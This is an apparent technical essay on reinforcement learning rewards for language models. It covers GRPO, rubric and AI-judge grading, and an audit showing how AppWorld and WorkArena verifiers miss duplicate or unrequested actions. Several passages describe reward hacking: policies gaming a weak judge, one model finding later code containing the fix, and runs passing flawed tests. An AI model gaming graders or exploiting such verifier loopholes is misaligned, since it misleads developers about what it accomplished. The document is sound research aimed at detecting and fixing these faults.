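# Rubric and AI-judge rewards for open-ended tasks, and why no stored state can verify them

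## How graded attempts train a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer program can often do the scoring. Nobody has a program that can tell whether medical advice is sound or an essay is good, so developers increasingly use a second language model to score such tasks, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Training then pushes the first model towards whatever the second one scores highly, so it is important that the scores are right, but this is hard to check. After a program grades a change to a database, someone else can inspect the database to check the grade, but there is usually nothing to inspect that would show whether an essay's grade was correct.

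### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. It receives a prompt that states a task, and its attempt at the task is called a rollout. A rollout can be a single written answer or a long series of steps in which the policy searches documents, edits files or clicks through a website. A grader gives the rollout a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the policy's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, and the process repeats with the slightly changed policy.

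Graders that are programs, such as suites of software tests, are called verifiers, and language models used as graders are called judges. Many papers also call judges verifiers, which blurs a useful distinction. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the start-ups that build training tasks. Several said that one task costs between $200 and $2,000, and the company Mechanize estimates that training on it then uses about $2,400 of computing. A faulty grader wastes that money and trains the policy to do the wrong thing.

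### GRPO, step by step

Suppose a grader gives an answer 0.6 out of 1. Whether training should encourage that answer depends on how well the policy usually does on the same prompt. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gets the expectation from the policy's own answers:

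1. Sample a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. Grade each answer.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The outcome is the answer's advantage.
5. Make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model, used groups of 16. Two limits keep the policy from changing too sharply. One caps how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability. The other penalizes the policy's KL divergence from a reference version, which measures how far its distribution over answers has moved from the reference's.

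In one example, a judge assigns rewards to four answers to a question about a sprained ankle. The rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.19.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.53 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.07 |

Training makes answer A more likely and D less likely, and it leaves B alone. GRPO compares the answers only with each other, so if all four are bad, it still reinforces the least bad one. The same advantage applies to every token (roughly, every word) of an answer, so training reinforces a false sentence in answer A as much as the rest of it.

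If the judge misreads answer D and gives it 0.8, the mean rises to 0.7, which changes the credit of every answer in the group. Training now reinforces D, which has moved above the mean, and discourages B, which has dropped below it even though neither B nor its score has changed.

If all four answers score 0.6, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens when a policy fails or solves a maths problem on every attempt, because no attempt is better than another. Bay and Yearick (2026) worked this out exactly for right-or-wrong rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If *k* of *G* answers are right, the update follows the contrast between the right and wrong answers, scaled by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. For four answers, the scale is 0.5 when two are right, 0.43 when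 one or three are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

Unanimous groups are very common. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts is unanimous with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*, which is 66% for a group of eight on a problem the policy solves one time in twenty. Across the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick put the rate at 44% for groups of eight. One variant of the algorithm, DAPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more. Unanimous groups are also why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the policy solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

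Judges that give fractional scores produce fewer exact ties, but that isn't obviously an improvement. Suppose four answers score 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59. GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which is also tiny here, so the top answer gets an advantage of +1.41. That is nearly as much as answer A got for scoring 0.3 above the mean. If the 0.01 lead is only noise in the judge's scoring, GRPO trains on that noise at close to full strength. Dr. GRPO, a variant, skips the division, so the advantage stays small.

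### Four sources of reward

GRPO works the same way whatever produces the rewards. In practice they come from four places.

The first method to become standard was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model trained on human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer, and then trained the policy to raise the reward model's score. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. All the human judgement comes before the reinforcement learning, during which no person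 looks at the answers that earn the rewards.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the contractors with a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used it to make an assistant less harmful, keeping human labels only for helpfulness. They first trained the policy on its own answers, after a model had criticised and revised them. A model then picked the better of two answers to each harmful request, according to a written principle drawn from a list of roughly ten. They trained a preference model on these choices, and it supplied the reward.

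In that design, the judge's opinion reaches the policy only through the preference model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, also tried training without that intermediate model. They asked a language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10, averaged the possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gave each, and used the result as the reward. One motive was that a reward model trained on the early policy's answers becomes outdated as the policy's answers change. Human evaluators preferred summaries from this direct version to those of the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 73% for ordinary RLHF and 71% for RLAIF with a reward model. They also estimated that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Later work with rubric judges mostly uses the direct method.

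An answer key is much simpler. A program compares the policy's final answer with the known correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* describes having the policy put its answer in a marked box so the program can find it.

Code execution suits tasks where many answers could be right. A program runs the policy's code against test cases, or reads what the rollout changed in a system, and computes the reward from the result. Any solution that behaves correctly can pass, including one that nobody had thought of.

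Researchers usually group answer keys and code execution together as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced for RLHF with a checking function in place of the reward model. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the main difficulty with human feedback is estimating what people want from noisy comparisons, while verifiable rewards give a cleaner signal but successes may be rare and hard to find. The survey also points out that a verifiable reward captures a narrow idea of quality and doesn't directly measure tone, safety or helpfulness.

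### State, trace and reward hacking

State means the files, records and settings in the task's environment when the rollout ends. If someone asks an assistant to move a dental appointment to Thursday, the state is the entry in the dentist's calendar afterwards.

A trace is the log of the policy's actions and of what its tools returned. It may not match the state, just as a parcel's tracking history can say "delivered" when there is nothing at the door.

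Code-execution rewards often depend on state. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the policy has to fix a bug in a software project, and the grader runs the project's tests on the repaired files. If a copy of those files is kept, someone else can run different tests on them later.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. If a call centre pays its staff for short calls, some of them will hang up on difficult customers, which shortens the average call but makes the service worse. The same thing happens in training, even if the model has no intention to cheat, because GRPO reinforces whatever scores above the group's mean. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. Program-based verifiers can be hacked too. One interviewee described a model that could pass a bug-fixing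 task by looking up later versions of the project, which already contained the fix.

### From learned rewards to rubrics

By the end of 2022, Constitutional AI had shown that written principles and a model's judgement could replace many thousands of human labels. Around the same time, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training optimizes heavily for a learned reward of any kind. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but past a certain point the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

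The curves were regular enough to fit with short formulas. Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the one it started from. For best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the gold score follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* sets how fast quality improves at the start and *β* how fast the proxy's errors catch up. Quality peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and by *d* = *α*/*β* the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the formula is *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty, at least in this set-up, worked like stopping early and brought no better trade-off. The obvious weakness is that the gold standard was itself a model, so the curves show departures from that model's preferences rather than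 from anyone's actual opinion. Still, the best-of-*n* formula, which the researchers had chosen using values of *n* up to 1,000, went on to predict the results at 60,000, so the pattern was not just a loose fit to a few points.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a clean rule for how much comparison data helps, which Gao and colleagues never found. The achievable gain grows roughly as √(min{log *M*, *K*}), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed in training. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a model as the gold standard, the rule explained 97 to 99% of the variation. It offers little hope of fixing a learned reward with more data, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%.

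Verifiable rewards offered a way around the problem for mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* cites reward hacking as a reason for not using learned reward models in its reasoning training. Trained with only rule-based rewards, its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. General requests had no rules to check against, so the developers used reward models for those, including one trained on 66,000 comparisons made by another AI model. In the final stage of training, they used these preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because they had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

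That left open-ended tasks with the weaker kind of reward. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, think this gap is why rubrics, first used to evaluate models, came to be used to train them. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, says rubrics developed gradually, with no single inventor, as people gave AI judges more detailed instructions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, put rubrics into the GRPO loop for medicine and science. For each prompt, their policy wrote 16 answers and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In the best-performing version, the judge gave each answer one overall rating with that prompt's rubric in view. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations, the resulting model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini also graded the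 test, so part of that gain may be a better fit to one judge's habits. A gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is harder to attribute to those habits, because the questions have right answers.

Gunjal and colleagues present RLVR as the special case of their method in which the rubric has a single criterion that a program can check. The algebra is correct, but it treats program-checked and model-judged criteria as the same kind of term, even though good prose can produce a wrong grade only on the model-judged ones. The pattern that Gao and colleagues found has since appeared with rubrics too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a weak judge. The training reward kept rising while the score from a panel of three stronger judges, which were not used in training, levelled off.

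## How a rubric and a judge produce a reward

Gunjal and colleagues released their medical training questions and the rubrics. One question concerns a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood). The policy has to determine how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours.

A standard formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of how much alkali his blood lacks, here 40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer includes this calculation but recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast could harm him. Choosing 150 is a clinical judgement that no formula supplies, and a good answer has to explain it, so comparing the policy's final number with an answer key would miss most of what matters.

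### Writing the criteria and applying them

GPT-4o wrote the rubric for this question. Its prompt contained the question, the reference answer and instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a weight. Essential criteria get a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, and optional ones 1 or 2. "Pitfall" criteria describe common mistakes and get −1 or −2.

GPT-4o produced seven criteria. The two essential ones are applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. Explaining why the first dose should be partial has a weight of 4. Showing the calculation and using the patient's own measurements each have a weight of 3, and interpreting the base deficit has a weight of 2. The pitfall, failing to mention the danger of correcting too fast, has a weight of −1.

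*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) prints in full the instructions its judge uses to apply such criteria. Each request contains the conversation and a single criterion, and the judge returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them. But a list that begins with "such as" only gives examples, so an answer can pass without mentioning any of them. Li and colleagues use a program instead of the judge for criteria that a program can check, like a word limit.

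A judge can easily reverse its verdict on a criterion that describes a fault. If the criterion is "the answer is overly verbose", the correct verdict on a concise answer is "false", which is the good result. The judge's instructions include two worked examples of this.

Judging each criterion separately requires many verdicts. Medical questions in RubricHub have more than 30 criteria on average, and Li and colleagues sample eight answers to each question, so one question needs around 240 verdicts. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) list this growth in judge requests as a drawback of rubric rewards. The requests are affordable if the judge is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run with 50 steps, 32 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and about seven criteria per answer. The judge cost about $12 in total, less than a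 tenth of a cent per answer.

### Turning the verdicts into one number

Mahmoud and colleagues give the usual formula in a form that covers both merits and faults. Let *w* be a criterion's weight, and let *g* be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

*R* = [ Σ₊ *w* · *g* + Σ₋ |*w*| · (1 − *g*) ] / Σ |*w*|,

where Σ₊ runs over the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ over those with negative weights, and the sum in the denominator over all of them. An answer earns points for each merit it has and each fault it avoids, and the division puts the result between 0 and 1.

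A shortened rubric for the bicarbonate question shows the arithmetic. The first three criteria and their weights come from the real rubric. The last criterion, which describes a more serious fault, was added for the example.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours | 5 |
| Shows the calculation that leads to 780 | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 |
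| Says that the patient can have all 780 at once | −4 |

Suppose an answer recommends the right dose, shows the calculation and avoids the fault, but never interprets the base deficit. Its reward is (5 + 3 + 4)/14 = 0.86. If it had added that the patient could have the whole amount at once, it would have lost the 4 points for avoiding the fault and scored 8/14 = 0.57.

A blank answer would score 4/14 = 0.29 because it doesn't recommend an overdose, but this makes no difference under GRPO. Every answer to the question starts with the same 4 points and has the same divisor of 14. Subtracting the group's mean removes the 4 points, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 14. The advantages are the same as if the reward were the sum of the signed weights of the criteria that hold.

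Putting a floor under the reward changes the training signal. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, weight the main criteria at 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 by severity, subtract penalties for faults, and set any negative total to zero. With such a floor, an answer to the bicarbonate question that interprets the base deficit but recommends the overdose totals 2 − 4 = −2 points and gets a reward of zero. A blank answer gets the same reward, so the policy can't learn which of the two is worse. Floors also cause problems in evaluation. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that almost every method tried on models with 7 or 14 billion parameters scored zero on the hard portion of HealthBench, where the official score also stops at zero.

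### Other ways to combine the verdicts

In a weighted sum, several minor merits can offset a serious fault. The next table shows how four possible answers to the bicarbonate question score under the weighted sum and two alternatives. "All required" gives 1 only if the answer has every merit and avoids the fault. The veto uses the weighted sum but gives zero to any answer with the fault.

| Answer | Weighted sum | All required | Veto |
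|---|---|---|---|
| A: right dose and calculation | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| B: all three merits, but allows the overdose | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| C: calculation and base deficit, no dose | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| D: right dose only | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

Answer B gets a higher weighted sum than C and D, even though B could kill the patient. C and D tie, although a doctor in a hurry could use only D. Yazdani and colleagues note more generally that different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward.

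The real rubric has this problem too. Gunjal and colleagues told GPT-4o in their prompt that an answer is invalid if it misses an essential criterion. But when they tested a weighted sum, they gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. The weights of the seven bicarbonate criteria total 5.3, so an answer that meets all of them except the safe dose still scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81.

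Requiring an answer to meet every criterion fixes this but makes the reward much harder to earn. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, write the reward as a product of the verdicts, so one failure makes it zero. They note that such a reward becomes exponentially sparse as criteria are added, though they didn't train a model with it. If a policy meets each of 19 criteria 90% of the time, independently, it meets all 19 only 14% of the time. Most groups would then contain few successes or none. The four answers above all get zero, so GRPO provides no training signal from them. The rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly rejects one criterion in twenty would fail a perfect answer 62% of the time.

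A veto is a compromise that keeps partial credit for ordinary merits but prevents them from offsetting a dangerous fault. Because the reward then depends heavily on a single verdict, a veto makes most sense for faults that the judge can recognise reliably.

Yazdani and colleagues want to replace fixed points. They borrow from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate a candidate's ability from right and wrong answers. A network reads each criterion and predicts how difficult it is and how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The reward is an estimate of the answer's quality based on the whole pattern of verdicts. This assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. That may hold for many rubrics, but it's doubtful when a policy can explain the chemistry well and still get the dose wrong.

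The judge can also combine the criteria itself by reading the whole rubric and returning one rating from 1 to 10, as in Gunjal and colleagues' best version. This takes one request instead of seven and needs no numerical weights, but a reader can't tell from a rating of 7 which criteria the answer failed. With 16 answers per question and only ten possible ratings, some answers must tie.

As a baseline, Gunjal and colleagues had the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 using almost the same prompt without the rubric, which left the criteria for a good answer up to the judge. They also tried giving the judge the reference answer and asking for a rating relative to it.

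In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers, as in the work of Bai and colleagues. Choosing is often easier than assigning a number, but the choices must then be converted into a reward for each answer. One option is to compare every pair in the group and use each answer's share of wins as its reward, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 answers. Comparing each answer with one fixed alternative takes only 16 comparisons, but the reward can then only be a win or a loss.

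The evidence that careful weighting matters is weak. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels. Removing the pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so breadth seems to matter more than precise weights. Li and colleagues scored 66.2 on HealthBench without negative criteria and 63.2 with them. They attribute the difference to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria. If so, the penalties in the formula help only when the judge can apply them correctly.

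### Who should write the rubric

HealthBench is the best-known source of expert-written rubrics. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 48,562 criteria, almost ten for each of its 5,000 conversations. The conversations came from synthetic generation and from people trying to trip models up. The 1,000 most difficult form a subset called HealthBench Hard. The 2025 survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* warns that good average scores on the benchmark hide much weaker worst-case performance, including in emergencies.

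Writing criteria that a judge can apply takes testing as well as medical knowledge. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 prompts. The expert first reads several models' answers and restates what the user wants. After drafting a criterion, the expert grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees. The expert then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge wrongly marked the words "his heart" as a violation. The expert fixed this by rewriting the criterion to define poetic alliteration.

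This work is slow, and it grows with the training set because each prompt normally has its own rubric, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt would take less effort, but when Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed list covering things like correctness and concision, it did worse than rubrics specific to each question.

Most large datasets therefore use models to write the rubrics. RubricHub has about 110,000 rubrics, covering medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Li and colleagues built it in stages and measured what each stage added by training a 14-billion-parameter model on the medical rubrics from that stage. With rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single pass, the model scored 60.9 on HealthBench. Adding a reference answer and a list of principles for good rubrics raised the score to 63.8, and merging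 criteria from several models raised it to 65.0. In the last stage, a model compared two excellent answers and wrote harder criteria that could distinguish them, which raised the score to 66.2.

Gunjal and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of rubric writers. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, changing only the reward, and tested it on 1,000 other prompts. In the three versions with a rubric, the judge read the rubric and then gave an overall rating.

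| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither rubric nor reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that had not seen the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model that had seen the reference | 35.9% |

Compared with plain ratings, a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and so did a rubric that a model wrote without a reference. A rubric based on the reference added 12. So a good part of the advantage over plain ratings comes from giving the judge something specific to look for, whether a reference or a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric version "significantly surpasses" rating against a reference, but the difference in these results is 0.3 points.

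The physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage, since physicians also wrote the rubrics for the test, but rubrics that a model wrote using the reference answers did at least as well. The model's rubrics still drew on clinicians' expertise, because clinicians had approved HealthBench's reference answers. This suggests that having experts supply good answers and a model turn them into criteria would use experts' time more efficiently.

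Other comparisons favor human-written rubrics. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues cite a result that judges are about 27 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with model-written ones. Surge AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but other groups have found smaller differences in the same direction. *RUBAS* (2026), on training safer agents, compared rubrics for 200 training tasks and found that the human-revised ones were generally stricter. The revisions mainly tightened criteria that were too lenient or too vague. In *RubricRAG* (2026), human rubrics helped a judge pick the better answer most accurately when they were specific to the question. A rubric's accuracy may also matter less in training than in these comparisons, because errors in different directions partly cancel out over thousands of prompts, although consistent leniency wouldn't.

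Research reports are harder to write rubrics for, because a model working from memory may not know what the relevant evidence is. *DR Tulu* (2025) deals with this by updating the rubric during training. A model reads the policy's latest reports and proposes new criteria, and the system keeps those on which the reports differ most. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order by first collecting documents on a topic. It then breaks the topic into smaller questions that the documents can answer, and uses those questions to write the research task and its rubric. A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. The rubric makes up half the reward, and format, citations and use of search make up the rest. With 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, the DEEPRUBRIC model matched or beat DR Tulu's, which used about 13 times as many.

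### Why developers use rubrics, and how they measured the gains

Rubrics help developers build a reward that works on open-ended tasks and doesn't require an expensive judge. When Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with a small judge, Qwen-7B, adding a rubric raised the score from 22.0% to 26.7%, which was higher than the scores with larger Qwen judges, with or without a rubric. But with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rubric added only 0.1 points.

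Rubicon, one of the larger efforts, uses more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both. Its open-weight model, Rubicon-Preview, gained 5.2% on open-ended benchmarks from about 5,000 training samples. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which proposes a competing method, compared Rubicon-Preview with the model it was trained from. Rubicon-Preview scored higher on several open-ended benchmarks, with the largest gain on Arena-Hard, where a model judges the answers. But it scored lower on IFEval and IFBench, where programs check whether answers follow precise instructions.

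Because of that contrast, the table separates the main studies' results into those graded by a judge and those graded by a program or an answer key. The RubricHub row compares Li and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model with the official chat version of the same base model.

| Training | Result when a model judges | Result with a program or answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards | HealthBench: up to 31% relative gain | GPQA-Diamond: up to 7% relative gain |
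| Rubicon | Arena-Hard: better | IFEval and IFBench: worse |
| RubricHub | HealthBench: 46.7 to 69.3; Arena-Hard: 21.0 to 74.4 | IFEval: 85.6 to 92.6; GPQA-Diamond: 51.1 to 58.5 |
| ComplexConstraints | Held-out criteria met: 57.9% to 73.4%; AdvancedIF: 28.2% to 36.6%; MultiChallenge: 41.1% to 51.2% | None |
| Long documents | GDP.pdf: 11.0% to 24.5%; GDPval: 0.571 to 0.746 | None |

Like Rubrics as Rewards, RubricHub improved results on tests that need no judge, so its policy learned more than how to meet a judge's criteria. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, found the same with rubrics based on scientific documents that were available to the judge but not to the policy. Their model reached 71.7% of the available reward on held-out rubrics and also improved on mathematics and science tests. But the gains on judged tests are much larger. RubricHub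 gained 23 and 53 points on judged tests, and about 7 on each test without a judge. Part of the difference may be because IFEval, which needs no judge, left little room to improve. I still expect the judged figures to overstate the gain in quality.

RubricHub's main result is a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 30,000 of the best answers from GPT-5.1 before reinforcement learning, but this explains little of the result, because reinforcement learning alone reached 66.2. The rubrics clearly mattered, because the score rose from 47.7 to 62.1 when Li and colleagues kept Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions and replaced only the rubrics. Some of that rise may have come from using newer models to write the criteria.

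For ComplexConstraints, a model graded every test of the 4-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained on about 900 prompts, with the fraction of criteria met as its reward. The held-out prompts came from the same experts as the training prompts, so the gains on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, which other teams designed, are more persuasive. MultiChallenge consists of long conversations, whereas all the training prompts were single requests. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues caution that they trained only once, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. They also trained a much larger model with rubrics in a simulated company, which raised its scores on three outside tests of tool use by 4.5 to 7.4 points. Programs do most of the grading on those tests, so these gains are better evidence than the model-graded ones that training on expert rubrics produces real improvement.

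The long-document study trained Kimi-K2.7, an open-weight model, on 1,465 tasks that experts had written about professional PDFs. GDP.pdf counts a task as passed only if the answer meets every criterion. GDPval tests broader professional work with tools, and GPT-5.4 Mini was the judge both for this test and during training. The gains on the two tests came from different stages of training. Before any rubric reward, the model went through a round of distillation, learning from a copy of itself that could read feedback on an earlier attempt. That round raised the GDPval score from 0.571 to 0.742, nearly all of the eventual gain, and the first round of rubric training then lowered it to 0.703. The final score of 0.746 comes from one of three evaluation runs. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen set the other two aside because about 40% of the attempts in them had ended after a single message. On GDP.pdf,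 distillation raised the pass rate only from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the first round of rubric training raised it to 24.5%.

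## How stored state lets an execution-based reward be checked

Programs make grading mistakes too, but when the task's state is saved, someone else can prove the mistake and repair the program. For example, one task in AppWorld, a benchmark in which language models operate simulated everyday apps, requires the policy to send a Venmo payment request to each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. If a policy sends the same three and then repeats the last one, one coworker gets two requests for the same dinner and an extra notification, but the run still passes AppWorld's tests.

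*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) identifies this mistake and confirms it from the database, where the fourth request is visible. A correct run has to make the requested change (the postcondition) and leave everything else as it was (the frame condition). The duplicate run satisfies the postcondition, because every coworker who owes money has a request for the right amount, but it violates the frame condition, because nobody asked for a second copy.

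### Planting an error in a correct run

The audit adapts mutation testing, in which programmers put a bug into working software to see whether its tests fail. Here the correct run plays the part of the software, and the verifier plays the part of the tests. The procedure has five steps:

1. Reset the environment and run the reference solution, which the verifier must pass.
2. Edit the solution by hand so that it contains one error. The edit can leave out required work, enter a wrong value or add a change that nobody requested.
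3. Run the edited solution from a fresh start.
4. Read the saved state with separate code to see what the edit actually did.
5. Call the benchmark's own verifier, unmodified.

A pass counts as a false positive only if step 4 has shown that the outcome was wrong, because a planted "error" can be harmless. Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks (three versions of each of 16 templates), and AppWorld's tests passed 39 of these runs. In 33 of the 39, the repeat added nothing to AppWorld's count of database changes, as when a policy likes a song it has already liked. These 33 passes are not confirmed false positives, but they may not all be harmless, because the counts don't show whether any stored value changed.

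The other 6 passes were confirmed false positives. They came from the three versions of the dinner task and the three versions of a music-queue task, in which the repeat added the same song twice. In three other templates, the repeat also changed the database, and the tests correctly rejected it.

The tests for the dinner task check that the policy hasn't edited or deleted any existing request, then put the new requests into a dictionary with one entry per coworker. They miss the duplicate because two identical requests to the same coworker become a single entry before the comparison with the expected amounts. The song tests compare sets, which also ignore repeats.

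Adding one assertion per template fixed this. For the dinner task, the assertion requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money. For the song task, it requires the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The patched tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed all 13 earlier agent runs on these tasks that the original tests had passed. In one of those 13, the agent had started playing music without being asked, which neither version of the tests detected and which the added song count does not check.

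A more general fix is to compare the whole final database with the expected one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks whose evaluator does this, so it detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects without a separate assertion for each. The comparison is difficult because some fields, such as timestamps, legitimately vary, and some tasks have several acceptable end states.

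Even a perfect comparison of final states can miss a mistake that the agent later undoes. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the final balance is correct, but *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) still counts the second charge as a duplicate. Detecting the duplicate requires a record of every write as well as the final state.

### Whether the duplicate matters for training

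Three published training methods, CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit, use AppWorld tasks, including the dinner task. They compute rewards entirely from the test results, so the duplicate run earns the same maximum reward as the correct run, and GRPO would reinforce both equally.

Policies sometimes repeat payment requests. In AppWorld's published baselines, 249 runs created a payment request. Of these, 29 repeated the call with identical contents, and 6 of the 29 left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed, so the repeats earned no undeserved passes. But these runs were on other tasks, some of which have tests that count the requests.

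A likely cause is a timeout that leaves the agent unsure whether its first request went through. Checking before trying again doesn't always help, because the first request may still be on its way. The solution in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* is to send both attempts with the same key, so the service can recognise the repeat and carry out the request only once.

Abrich didn't train a policy, so nobody knows yet whether training on the faulty tests would make duplicates more common. I suspect it would mostly fail to reduce the duplicates a policy already creates, since a duplicate gets no extra reward.

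### A check that loses its evidence

WorkArena, the other benchmark in the audit, has tasks on ServiceNow, a web platform for workplace services. Its form verifier does include a frame check. A script in the page sets a flag when the policy changes a field outside the task, and the verifier gives zero reward if it finds the flag. But the flag is stored in the page, so it is lost when the policy submits the form and a new page loads.

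For each test, Abrich ran a correct solution and an edited version that filled in an unrequested field, then read the saved record through a separate interface. In all 36 valid pairs, the edited run saved the unrequested value and the verifier, called once after submission, passed the run. These pairs covered only 12 fields on two of the four forms. Another 48 pairs were unusable, mostly because WorkArena gave each copy of a hardware task a different serial number.

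Some training set-ups call the verifier after every step, so a further experiment tested that with the same 12 fields. The result depended on the type of field and when the run filled it:

| Extra field | When the run filled it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | First | Rejected in all 12 runs |
| Drop-down | Last | Rejected in all 4 runs |
| Text, or link to another record | Last | Full reward in all 8 runs |

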